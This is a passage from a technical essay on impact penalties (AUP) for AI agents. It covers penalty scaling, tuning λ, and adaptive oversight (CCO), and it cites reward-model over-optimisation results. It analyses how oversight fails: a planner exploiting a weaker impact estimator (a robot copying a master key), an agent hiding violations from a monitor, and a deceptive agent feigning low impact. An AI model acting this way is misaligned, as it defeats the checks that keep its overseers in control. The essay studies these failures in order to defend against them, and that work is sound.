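where N is the impact budget. Because utilities in the 2018 version lie between 0 and 1, a plan with more than N paperclips' worth of impact always scores below doing nothing. The agent recalculates the unit as its circumstances change, so Turner expected the budget to stay roughly the same even for an agent with a solar system's worth of computing hardware. Such an agent might still make more paperclips, by using its budget more efficiently.

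The weak point is that a unit close to zero makes every penalty enormous. Turner acknowledged that small denominators are generally a bad idea in a utility function but thought this one was acceptable. He was more worried about a unit so large that it would allow too much impact. To prevent this, he suggested taking the smallest non-zero impact among 50 similar actions, and then the smallest such value the agent had ever calculated. If the unit was exactly zero, the agent would do nothing and could tell its designers to take it offline.

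Taking the minimum works badly when the estimates are noisy. As an invented example, suppose there is one auxiliary goal, making a paperclip changes its attainable value by 0.01, and each learned value has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 5. A single measurement of the unit then averages about 5.6, nearly all of it noise, which makes the penalty over 500 times too weak. The smallest of *n* measurements averages about 9/*n*, so the unit falls to about 0.009 after 1,000 steps and 0.000009 after a million. The unit keeps shrinking as the agent runs, which makes the agent more and more passive.

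Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, the first version of their paper on AUP, offer two ways to scale the penalty. The designer can divide it by the penalty of some mild action, which is the paperclip idea again, or by the total attainable value after doing nothing. Their experiments used the total, which is the Scale term in the AUP formula. The total is normally large, so it is less vulnerable to noise, but it works only if all the auxiliary rewards are positive.

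Adding a constant to an auxiliary reward shows why. In a world that runs indefinitely, this doesn't change how to pursue the goal. With γ at 0.996, adding 1 to the reward for every step raises every attainable value by 250, so the differences between actions stay the same while Scale grows. In the vase example, where the two goals had attainable values of 100 each, adding 1 to both rewards raises Scale from 200 to 700 and lowers the penalty for breaking the vase from 0.34 to 0.10. Adding 10 lowers it to 0.013, which is less than what the robot would lose by the delay, so the robot breaks the vase.

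Subtracting a constant from both rewards is worse. Subtracting 0.4 makes Scale exactly zero. Subtracting 0.41 makes it −5, which turns the penalty for breaking the vase into a bonus of 13.5.

| Denominator | Task reward × 10 | Auxiliary rewards × 10 | Constant added to auxiliary rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Penalty counts a tenth as much | Penalty counts ten times as much | No change |
| Total attainable value after doing nothing | Penalty counts a tenth as much | No change | Penalty changes size and may change sign |
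| Penalty of a mild action | Penalty counts a tenth as much | No change | No change |

Dividing by the penalty of a mild action removes both effects of the auxiliary rewards, because a constant cancels out of every difference. The denominator in Equation 5 is also a difference, but it grows with the impact the penalty is meant to measure.

No denominator in the table adjusts for the size of the task reward. Turner and colleagues found that when λ was above 1, their Q-learning agent never ended an episode by reaching the goal, whichever random goals they drew, because the penalty for ending the level then exceeded the reward. It is useful for a value of λ to mean the same thing in different environments, but this limit depends on the reward. It was 1 because reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and it would have been 10 if the reward had been 10.

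Turner later said that the SafeLife agents had managed without the normalisation and that he would probably leave it out. Without it, λ has to compensate for all the differences in units, so a designer would have to find a new λ for each environment.

### Lowering λ until the agent is useful

To choose the weight, Turner proposed starting with a very small impact budget and raising it slowly, stopping as soon as the agent does something useful. This means starting with a high λ and lowering it. Turner and colleagues suggested the same procedure after finding that their agent caused side effects only at low values of λ. SafeLife's training schedule instead started with a low weight and raised it, which was acceptable only because damage to a simulated grid doesn't matter.

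Starting with a small budget is partly a precaution against deception. An agent with bad aims and a large budget might pretend to have little impact. If the designers start low, the same agent has only a small budget, and Turner argued that it would have no reason to hold back for the benefit of a later version with a larger budget.

An early reader of Turner's essay objected that people would be tempted to keep raising the budget, since each increase might make the agent more useful. Turner agreed but saw no way to find the lowest workable and safe setting automatically without building in human values.

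He later proved how much room the procedure leaves. Call a plan's reward *u* and its impact *I*. For a reinforcement learning agent, these are the discounted totals of reward and unweighted penalty over a whole policy. If plan *b* has both more reward and more impact than plan *a*, the agent prefers *b* once

λ < (u_b − u_a) / (I_b − I_a)

The right-hand side is the extra reward *b* yields per unit of extra impact. When λ is high enough, the agent chooses the highest-reward plan among those with the least impact, which normally means doing nothing. As λ approaches zero, the agent becomes an ordinary reward maximiser. Each plan in between is the best choice over at most one continuous range of λ.

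Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Satisfactory plans have rewards from u_low to u_high and impacts of at most I_sat, and every catastrophic plan has an impact of at least I_cat. The safe range is then

(1 − u_low) / (I_cat − I_sat) < λ < (u_high − u_low) / I_sat

When λ is below its upper limit, the best satisfactory plan scores higher than anything less useful, including doing nothing. When λ is above its lower limit, every satisfactory plan scores higher than every catastrophic one, even a catastrophe with the maximum reward of 1. If satisfactory plans have rewards of 0.4 to 0.7 and catastrophes have at least ten times their impact, the upper limit is 4.5 times the lower one. A designer who lowers λ by a tenth at a time would then find a satisfactory plan long before a catastrophic one.

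The designer needs to know the ratio between the impacts of catastrophic and satisfactory plans, which Turner accepted would rest on informal reasoning, but doesn't need to list every possible plan or know how much the reward overrates the catastrophic ones. The result gives only the relative width of the safe range, so λ = 1 is not necessarily a safe starting value. Turner suggested starting with an impact budget of one paperclip and raising it by the same amount each time, which brings back the problem of measuring that unit.

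### What an underestimate does to the safe range

The theorem assumes that the agent uses the exact penalty. An example shows what happens when it uses an estimate. The example applies Turner's criterion to invented numbers and doesn't come from a published study. A reasonable plan has a reward of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1, a catastrophic plan has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1, and doing nothing scores 0.

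With exact penalties, the reasonable plan beats doing nothing when λ is below 5, because 0.5 − 0.1λ is then positive. The catastrophic plan beats the reasonable plan only when λ is below about 0.56, because 1 − λ then exceeds 0.5 − 0.1λ. The designer can therefore reduce λ by a factor of nine after the agent first becomes useful before it prefers the catastrophic plan.

Now suppose the estimator gives the catastrophic plan a penalty of 0.15. As λ decreases, that plan starts to beat doing nothing at about 6.7, before the reasonable plan does, so the agent chooses it. Lowering λ further doesn't help, because the catastrophic plan scores higher than the reasonable one at every λ below 10.

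| λ | Reasonable plan | Catastrophic plan, exact penalty | Catastrophic plan, estimated penalty of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.20 | −6.00 | −0.05 |
| 6 | −0.10 | −5.00 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −3.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

The safe range shrinks gradually as the estimate falls. If the estimated penalty of the catastrophic plan is *p*, the upper end of the range is 10(*p* − 0.1) times the lower end. This gives a factor of 9 for an accurate estimate, 4 for an estimate of 0.5 and 2 for an estimate of 0.3. Below 0.2 no safe range is left, so the guarantee fails. It can also fail in practice for estimates between 0.2 and 0.3, because a designer who halves λ each time may skip a range narrower than a factor of 2.

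An estimate of 0.2 for a penalty of 1 is a large error, but the agent may have many catastrophic plans to choose from. If each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.25, a single catastrophic plan gets an estimate below 0.2 less than 0.1% of the time. With a thousand such plans, at least one gets an estimate that low about half the time.

Lowering λ from a high value requires an especially accurate impact estimator. As λ falls, the first plan to score higher than doing nothing is the one with the highest ratio of reward to estimated penalty, and a plan can have a very high ratio just because the estimator missed most of its impact. A larger λ also selects more strongly for plans whose impact is underestimated, so this selection is strongest at the start of the procedure.

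A designer could detect the failure from a jump in reward. In the example, the agent's reward should rise from 0 to 0.5 when it first becomes active, but with the faulty estimate it rises straight to 1. Outside a simulator, the jump would appear only as the agent carried out the catastrophic plan. Each time the designer lowers λ, they therefore need to test the agent in simulation or have a person check its plan before it acts.

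### Adjusting λ while the agent runs

Overman and Bayati hand the adjustment of λ to a program that runs alongside the agent. They call the method Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), and the evaluators whose scores stand in for attainable values are its overseers. At each step:

1. The main model proposes several actions and scores their usefulness. The list always includes a cautious default, such as doing nothing.
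2. The overseers score every action, and an action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and the default's.
3. The program picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty, and breaks ties in favour of the default.
4. After the action, a monitor reports a loss between 0 for harmless and 1 for a full violation.
5. The program changes λ:

new λ = λ + η · (loss − α)

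Here α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η controls how quickly λ moves. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions cancel one violation, so λ stays level when one action in twenty is a violation.

The rule comes from conformal decision theory, a way of keeping an average loss near a target without assumptions about how situations arise. Let λ̄ be a weight at which the agent always picks the default, and λ₀ the starting weight. Overman and Bayati prove that after *n* actions

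average loss ≤ α + [ (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 ] / n

The proof follows from the update rule. Each violation raises λ, but once λ reaches λ̄, the agent picks only the default and violations stop. So λ never rises much above λ̄, which limits how far the total loss can exceed the target.

This holds only if the default is always harmless and the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the default. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, a λ₀ no higher than λ̄ + η, and a monitor that reports each loss correctly and immediately. The bound holds even if an opponent chooses future situations, because the proof does not assume that they will resemble past ones.

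CCO leaves out the Scale term because the program can compensate for a change of units by moving λ. Tests on code editing support this. Adding overseers made the penalty larger, but violation rates stayed near their targets. But the units still affect how long the adjustment takes. Suppose λ̄ is 5, λ₀ is 0, η is 0.1 and α is 0.05. In the worst case that Overman and Bayati construct, the first 53 actions would all be violations. Multiplying the usefulness scores by ten would raise λ̄ to 50 and the number of initial violations in the worst case to 527.

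### How well the adjustment worked

One set of experiments used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting someone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five overseers built on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each checked for one kind of wrongdoing, such as dishonesty or unfairness. The default was the option with the fewest violations, and the loss was the number of violations above that minimum. Each result averages ten runs of 100 steps, starting from λ = 0.

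| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The rates came fairly close to their targets. In the first game, the rate slightly exceeded the 5% target, which Overman and Bayati attribute to runs too short for the extra term in the bound to fade. The agent with a 15% target in that game earned as much reward as the one with no penalty, while in the other game the penalty always lowered the agent's reward.

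These tests helped the method considerably by giving it information that a deployed agent would rarely have. To choose the default, the program had to know before the agent acted how many violations each option involved. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5, the same model that was playing, supplied these counts. The loss as defined could also exceed 1, although the theorem assumes it can't.

In a code-editing test with an agent that its testers had made untrustworthy, harmful changes got through 9.7% of the time with a target of 10%, compared with 55% with no penalty. The penalty also lowered the share of tasks the agent solved from 29.0% to 15.3%. That share was 12.0% when the program always picked the default.

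Overman and Bayati also compared CCO with AUP at a fixed λ. Their agent crossed a grid inhabited by eight species that were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, and it did harm whenever it entered an occupied cell. Both methods used optimal action values for the eight species as their auxiliary scores. At nearly equal violation rates (22.5% for fixed AUP and 22.9% for CCO), CCO earned more reward (70 against 62). Its violation rate also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points compared with 1.3.

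Sample routes of 70 steps show where the difference came from. In winter, fixed AUP waited for up to 33 steps in a row and visited 19 cells, while CCO visited 36. CCO harmed fewer animals than fixed AUP in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), and slightly more in total. The program counted only whether a step did harm, so a step that harmed one animal raised λ as much as a step that harmed ten.

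### Averages and irreversible acts

A guarantee about the long-run average does little to prevent a single irreversible act. One catastrophe in 10,000 actions adds 0.0001 to the average loss, well within a target of 5%. The program raises λ after the catastrophe, when it is too late. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should run alongside checks on individual actions.

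The update rule may even make such an act more likely after a quiet period. Every harmless action lowers λ a little, so the agent takes greater risks until something goes wrong. If the first thing to go wrong is a catastrophe, the program detects that λ is too low only after the catastrophe has happened. Setting α to zero stops λ from falling, but then the program can never lower a weight that is too high.

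This method also depends on the monitor's accuracy. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in the reported losses tend to cancel out over time, but a consistent bias does not. If the monitor misses half of all violations, the program holds the recorded rate at the target while the true rate settles at about twice the target. An agent that learns to hide its violations would therefore get a lower λ.

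A second result in the paper is more useful against irreversible acts because it covers each individual action. Let *B* be the most by which any action's usefulness exceeds the default's, and let κ be the smallest penalty of any harmful action. If the weight λ is at least *B*/κ, the agent never chooses a harmful action. If errors in the overseers' scores can reduce that penalty by up to *e*, the required weight rises to *B*/(κ − *e*). Once *e* reaches κ, the proof no longer gives a safe weight.

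In the three-plan example, *B* and κ are both 1, and underestimating the catastrophic plan's penalty as 0.15 makes *e* 0.85. The weight λ needed to rule out the catastrophic plan is then 1/0.15, or about 6.7, but the reasonable plan is only worth doing if λ is below 5. A λ that high therefore also stops the agent from doing anything useful.

The designer has to know κ and *e* before deployment, and there is no obvious way to measure either for catastrophes that have never happened. The program could instead count small, reversible violations as losses, in the hope that they become more frequent before a large one, but this helps only if small and large violations have the same causes.

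### Constraints and non-linear combinations

A designer can limit the estimated impact instead of subtracting a penalty, and let the agent take the plan with the highest reward below that limit. Multiplying the task reward by ten then doesn't change which plan the agent takes, because the agent never trades reward against impact. The limit still depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

A limit on impact also holds however large the reward is. One commenter gave Turner the example of a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000, which a weighted penalty would allow. Turner replied that utility in his setting cannot exceed 1. *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?* describes low-impact AIs as attempts to put an absolute limit on how much an agent optimises. A weighted penalty sets such a limit only when the reward has a maximum.

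In the three-plan example, a designer could raise the limit slowly from zero. The reasonable plan becomes available at 0.1 and the catastrophic one at 1, so the safe limits span a factor of ten. If the estimator gives the catastrophic plan a penalty of only 0.15, the agent still finds the reasonable plan first. A weighted penalty already fails at that estimate, because it lets a high reward make up for extra estimated impact.

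Turner nevertheless preferred the weighted form, partly because it tends to postpone catastrophes longer when the estimates are right. If the catastrophic plan had a reward of 0.6 instead of 1, its extra reward would be small relative to its extra impact, and the agent wouldn't choose it until λ fell to 0.11. The safe range for λ would then be 45-fold, while the range for the limit would still be tenfold. An agent under a limit also has no reason to reduce its impact below that limit, so it would use the whole allowance for a tiny gain in reward.

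There are options between these two. *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) treats doing the task and avoiding damage as separate objectives. A maximin rule would maximise whichever objective is doing worst. Thresholded leximin, which earlier work had used for low-impact agents, first brings the safety objective up to a set level and then maximises the task objective. When doing nothing reaches that level, thresholded leximin amounts to a hard limit.

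Their own soft maximin functions avoid a fixed threshold. Each objective goes through a curve that magnifies losses and flattens gains, and the agent maximises the sum. One version uses

f(x) = ln(x + 1) for gains, and f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) for losses

This version therefore penalizes a small amount of impact about as much as a plain sum does, but it penalizes large amounts far more. Smith and colleagues tested their functions in small worlds. In one, where an agent carries bottles along a corridor and may drop and break them, the agent learned faster with this version than with the thresholded method.

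Applied to the three plans, with the penalty multiplied by an adjustable weight before it goes through the curve, soft maximin falls between the other two rules when the estimate is wrong. (This is again invented arithmetic, not a result from the paper.)

| Rule | Safe range with exact penalties | The reasonable plan comes first if the catastrophic plan's estimated penalty is above |
|---|---|---|
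| Weighted penalty | Ninefold | 0.20 |
| Soft maximin | Twelvefold | 0.155 |
| Hard limit | Tenfold | 0.10 |

The curves make the choice of units matter more. With a weighted penalty, multiplying both the reward and the penalty by 20 does not change which plan the agent chooses. With the soft maximin function and an extra weight of 1, the same change lowers the reasonable plan's score from 0.30 to −3.99, so the agent does nothing. Smith and colleagues left all their scaling factors at 1 and noted that adjusting them could be useful.

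All three rules fail when the catastrophic plan's estimated impact is below 0.10. The plan appears to have both a higher reward and a lower impact than the reasonable one, so any rule that ranks plans higher for more reward and less estimated impact will rank it above the reasonable plan, whatever the weight. Only a better estimate, or an agent that doesn't always take the highest-scoring plan, can prevent that.

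## Keeping the impact estimator as capable as the planner

An estimate that low may not appear until long after the designer has tested the estimator, because a better planner finds plans that a worse one never considered. In *Robustness to Scale*, Scott Garrabrant treats this as one of three ways a design can depend on how powerful an AI or its parts are.

A design is robust to *scaling up* if it doesn't rely on the AI being too weak to defeat it. Garrabrant tests this by asking what would happen if the AI fully maximised whatever it is optimising. AUP fails this test when an agent builds Armstrong's second robot, because only a capable agent can build one, and doing so evades the penalty even when it is computed exactly.

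A design is robust to *scaling down* if it doesn't rely on the AI being powerful enough. In *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), the AI safety company Conjecture describes such a design as one that still works when the AI is not optimal or perfect. Garrabrant's example is an AI that predicts how people would judge its actions and takes only those they would approve of. If its predictions are poor and its designers stack many predicted people together, the errors multiply, and the system may end up pursuing a more or less random goal. Garrabrant doubts that any system can keep working when it becomes weak enough, but thinks designers may be able to make it fail gracefully. An AUP agent with very noisy values fails fairly gracefully, because it mostly stands still.

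Robustness to *relative scale* concerns how powerful a system's parts are compared with each other. In Garrabrant's example, one part suggests plans and a verifier checks them for problems. If the suggester becomes much stronger than the verifier, it may exploit the verifier's weaknesses. In an agent with an impact penalty, the planner is the suggester and the impact estimator is the verifier.

### How the estimator falls behind

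Suppose λ is 1 and a delivery robot's planner looks only a few steps ahead. Its best plan is to carry boxes along the corridor. With more training, the planner looks further ahead and finds a second plan, which is to copy the caretaker's master key and take short cuts through the locked offices.

A master key helps with almost any goal that involves getting into a room, so the second plan has a large exact penalty. But the estimator learned its values from a robot that had never used a key. Its estimated value for the watering goal includes only the plants in the corridor, whether or not the robot has the key, so the key adds nothing to the estimated penalty.

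| Plan | Reward | Exact penalty | Exact score | Estimated penalty | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Master key | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The robot switches to the master key, although neither λ nor the estimator has changed. Raising λ can't reverse this, because the two plans have the same estimated penalty and the master key earns more.

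Attainable values are prone to this kind of error because each one is a maximum over everything the robot could do. If the estimator misses a way of using some object, the robot receives no penalty for acquiring or destroying it. New abilities are the hardest case because at first nobody has data on what else they can be used for.

In the 2018 definition of AUP, the impact estimator can't be less capable than the planner. The agent uses the same model of the world for planning and for the penalty, and it searches for the best way to pursue each auxiliary goal as thoroughly as it searches for its own best plan. In practice, searching that thoroughly for 30 auxiliary goals takes about 30 times the computation of planning the task, so a designer will be tempted to do less search for the auxiliary goals.

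Freezing the auxiliary values, as in SafeLife, widens the gap between the planner and the estimator because only the planner keeps improving. Even if the values keep updating, a robot that uses its key only for deliveries learns a lot about delivering with it but very little about watering with it.

### Replies to Garrabrant

Readers of Garrabrant's essay disagreed about how much relative scale matters. One commenter was ambivalent because designers can often get strong evidence, and fairly good theoretical arguments, about how capable the parts of a system are. The commenter's own proposal probably needed only the assumption that one more training update doesn't make a model much better.

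Another commenter replied that asymmetric games are a problem for this assumption. A model trained on both sides of such a game may improve faster at one than the other. If "not much better" refers to the same side before and after the update, the assumption doesn't limit the gap between the two sides. If the phrase refers to one side relative to the other, the assumption seems too strong to take for granted. The first commenter agreed that these were the interesting cases and that such a weak assumption would rarely be enough.

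A later commenter, adamShimi, doubted that robustness to relative scale was as fundamental as the other two kinds. The commenter saw no general reason to expect the parts of a system to differ much in power, especially in adversarial training, where both parts learn by the same method.

Small training updates alone won't keep the impact estimator as capable as the planner, because the two are trained differently. The planner trains on the task and benefits from every flaw in the estimate, while the estimator trains to be accurate on average, with no particular focus on the plans the planner will consider next. The argument from adversarial training would apply if the designer also trained the estimator against the planner, which none of the AUP experiments did. The point about measurement is more helpful, because a designer can check whether the planner has become more capable than the estimator.

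### Turner's expectation about stronger agents

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner predicted that AUP would be harder to get working and less robust in less intelligent agents, but would become fully robust some time before human level. He reasoned that weaker agents probably won't model the deep connections between their abilities to achieve different goals. For example, an agent that doesn't see how a master key could help it water plants can't penalise itself for taking the key.

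Turner applied the same idea to self-improvement. An agent has a reason to improve itself once it realises that this would help. He conjectured that AUP would penalise the improvement heavily from then on, because greater general ability raises the attainable value of nearly every goal.

Both arguments hold only if the penalty uses all the knowledge the planner has. The 2018 definition meets this condition, but an agent with a separate estimator does not, because its planner may have information about what a key can do that the estimator's values don't reflect. Turner also noted a possible exception, an improvement that works only when the agent pursues its own goal, and thought intent verification would rule it out. But ordinary training on one task produces this kind of improvement. The penalty never counts it because the designers do the training and the penalty covers only the agent's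 actions.

Turner gave no experimental evidence for his prediction, and the later tests all used weak agents in small or simplified worlds. Nobody seems to have varied an AUP agent's capability across a wide range and measured whether its penalty became more reliable. The prediction is plausible for an agent that uses all its knowledge to calculate the penalty, but it has little support for other agents.

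### Over-optimisation of reward models

The closest case that researchers have measured is in language model training. Developers train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then optimise a language model to get high scores from it. The reward model corresponds to the impact estimator and the language model to the planner.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this optimisation gets stronger. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people, and treated its score as the true, or "gold", score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 language models against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

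They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the optimised model answers just as the original did and grows as its answers become ones the original would rarely give. For best-of-n sampling it equals ln n − (n−1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n: gold = d · (α − β·d)

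reinforcement learning: gold = d · (α − β·ln d)

where α and β are constants for a given proxy. Both curves rise, peak and fall while the proxy score keeps climbing. In the best-of-n formula, the peak comes at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gold score is back where it started. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

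Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores. More data also helped above about 2,000 comparisons, but with fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data made a substantial difference, while training on the same data four times had no effect. There was also weak evidence that proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons withstood optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on.

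The most direct evidence on relative capability comes from Gao and colleagues, who optimised language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same small proxy. The larger model gained less, having started from better answers, but the gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between proxy and gold was almost the same. Unexpectedly, then, the bigger planner did not exploit the estimator more. The test was brief, used only two sizes of language model and compared them at equal amounts of optimisation. It suggests that a designer should worry more about how hard the planner searches than about how many parameters it has.

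Gao and colleagues also point out that independent normal noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. With such noise, a higher proxy score always means a higher gold score on average, as in the earlier calculations. So the search must have found answers whose proxy scores were wrong in some more systematic way.

The problem remains when one network does both jobs. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) still found that the reinforcement learning formula above fitted these algorithms' results when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score.

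### How much data a stronger search needs

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Suppose the true scores of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the reward model has *M* comparisons to learn from, and a fraction *p* of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that optimisation with a KL divergence of at most *K* can't raise the average true score by more than

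σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The data limit the optimiser because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and contain no information about the rest. The optimiser can therefore do no better than the best relevant answer among those 2*M*. The maximum of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws, so with p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.9σ to 5.2σ.

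Searching beyond that point can't improve the true score and risks over-optimisation, so *K* should grow roughly in line with ln(pM). For best-of-n sampling, this means the number of candidates the data can support grows at most in proportion to *M*. Aouad and colleagues show that gains of this order are achievable, but their method compares every answer with every other and supports a number of candidates proportional only to √M. A planner that searches ten times as many plans might therefore need ten to a hundred times as much data for its estimator.

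They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance, and the fit held across proxy sizes, with noisy labels and under two optimisation methods.

These numbers don't transfer directly to an impact penalty. An agent learns attainable values from experience, not from comparisons, so there is no obvious equivalent of *M*. The KL divergence is a natural measure for a language model that already gives sensible answers, but it means less for a robot that starts from random moves. The gold score is also a network's output, so the experiments measure estimation error but not specification error.

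An impact penalty may also be easier to exploit. Only the proxy score guided the search in the language-model experiments, whereas a task reward also pulls the planner towards powerful plans, where an impact estimator has the least data. Mistakes can also do more harm than the low score a bad answer gets in a test of this kind, since a bad plan might burn down the building. Two findings still seem likely to apply to impact penalties. The estimate diverges from the true value as the search gets stronger, and a better estimator with more data delays this.

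### Comparing the estimate with the exact penalty

A designer can look for the same separation in an agent with an impact penalty. The first check should be in a world small enough to solve. In a gridworld with a few thousand states, the designer can calculate every *Qᵢ* by setting all the values to zero and repeatedly applying the formula for *Q* to the whole table. Each pass multiplies the largest possible error by γ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a γ of 0.996, about 2,500 passes bring that error below 0.01.

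The designer then trains the estimator in that gridworld by the same method planned for the real task, including any freezing or compression. The estimator's penalties should be compared with the exact ones on a random sample of actions and, separately, on the actions that the planner chose. If the estimates are accurate for the random sample but too low for the chosen actions, the planner is exploiting the estimator's errors.

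Passing the test shows that the method can learn accurate penalties when the agent can explore nearly everything. It is weak evidence that the method would also work in larger worlds, where most states are unfamiliar, and no evidence that the exact penalty captures what people care about.

### Measuring closeness so that it limits regret

The designer also needs to decide how close the two penalties have to be. What matters is *regret*, the return lost by optimising the estimate instead of the exact reward. As a fraction of what was at stake, it is

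regret = (best return − return of the chosen policy) / (best return − worst return)

with all the returns calculated from the exact penalised reward. Many ways of measuring closeness put no limit on it.

EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) is an established measure of the distance between two reward functions. It first removes some differences that can't affect behaviour. For example, adding reward when a robot enters a room and subtracting a matching amount when it leaves changes the reward at many steps without changing which policy is best. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between what remains of the two functions, over a chosen distribution of transitions from one state to the next, and gives the distance as √((1−ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for exact opposites.

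The spread can include transitions that never happen. Suppose two reward functions give the same large rewards for walking through walls, and disagree only about whether to go round the vase or through it. Their EPIC distance can be arbitrarily close to zero, yet a robot that optimises one does as badly as possible on the other. A small EPIC distance limits the return lost, but the limit is proportional to the overall size of the reward function. That size can be enormous even when the best and worst policies differ very little in return, and then the limit is too loose to be a useful bound on regret.

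STARC (standardised reward comparison) metrics correct this by taking account of how the environment works. One version replaces each reward with

c(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) − V(s) + γ·V(s′) ]

where *V* is the return from following some fixed policy, such as moving at random, and E averages over the next states that can actually follow. Impossible transitions drop out. The designer divides each result by its overall size and measures the distance between the two. A small STARC distance guarantees that regret is small, and a large one guarantees that some choice of policies would produce large regret. For an impact penalty, the functions to compare are the complete training rewards, with the λ that the agent will use, since the same error in the penalty matters more when λ is high.

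The guarantee includes a constant that depends on the environment and can be large. Suppose an agent chooses once among a million plans. Their exact scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimated scores match them except for one plan, which has an exact score of −6 and an estimated score of 6. The exact and estimated scores have a correlation above 0.9999 and an EPIC distance of about 0.006. Their distance is about 0.012 under a STARC metric that averages squared differences. The agent nevertheless picks the worst plan, so its regret is 1.

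STARC metrics can use the largest difference instead of an average, which would expose the bad plan. Finding the largest difference means checking every plan, which is another reason to start with a world small enough to solve.

### Scoring the chosen plans with a second estimator

The exact penalty cannot be computed in larger worlds, so the second check uses the independently trained estimator described earlier, which was not used to choose the plan. In the example with 1,000 plans, this check revealed an average understatement of 0.32, but it would reveal only 0.03 if the two estimators' errors had a correlation of 0.9. The second estimator therefore needs its own data and its own compression of the robot's observations, and preferably a different kind of network.

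The designer also must not use the second estimator to choose between agents. Suppose the designer trains 20 agents, scores each one's plan with the second estimator and keeps the agent with the lowest penalty. If the plans have equal exact penalties and the second estimator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, its estimate for the chosen plan will be about 0.19 too low. The designer has then optimised against the second estimator too, and needs a third estimator.

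A pass shows that the planner isn't exploiting errors that only the first estimator makes. Both estimators could still miss what the master key can do if neither one's data included a robot with a key.

### Strengthening only the search

For the third check, the designer keeps the estimator, λ and the environment fixed and makes the planner stronger, for example by having it compare more plans or look further ahead. At each strength, the designer records the task reward, the estimated penalty and the penalty from the second estimator (or the exact penalty, where available).

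Some gap between the two penalties is normal. In the earlier table's example with λ at 1, the estimator understates the penalty by 0.26 for 10 plans, 0.54 for 1,000 and 0.81 for a million, but the exact penalty also falls as the number of plans grows. Whether the second penalty rises or falls is more informative than the size of the gap.

| What happens as the search gets stronger | Likely explanation |
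|---|---|
| Both penalties fall and the gap grows slowly | Ordinary selection among noisy estimates |
| The estimated penalty stays level or falls while the second one rises | The planner is reaching plans that the estimator misjudges |
| Both penalties rise along with the task reward | The estimate is working, but λ is too low |

The designer should vary one kind of search at a time. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar effect, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two. The methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

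The smooth curves for reward models suggest that a designer could measure weak searches and predict where a stronger one will start to do harm. Such a prediction is riskier for an agent that can acquire new abilities. A planner that looks nine steps ahead may show no sign of trouble if copying the key takes ten. Passing a test therefore covers only the search strengths that the designer tested, so the agent should not run with a stronger search.

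### Retraining the estimator on the planner's plans

The last step is to correct the errors that the other checks found. The designer collects the plans on which the estimators disagree most, works out better values for them, adds these to the training data and retrains the estimator. The planner then searches again.

The designer can improve value estimates even when exact values are unobtainable. To correct the estimate for the master key, the designer can place a robot with a key in a simulator and train it to water plants. The return it achieves is a lower bound on the attainable value, since the best policy does at least as well. If the robot achieves 150 where the estimator predicted 100, the prediction was too low by at least 50. For comparison, the designer can train a robot without the key for just as long.

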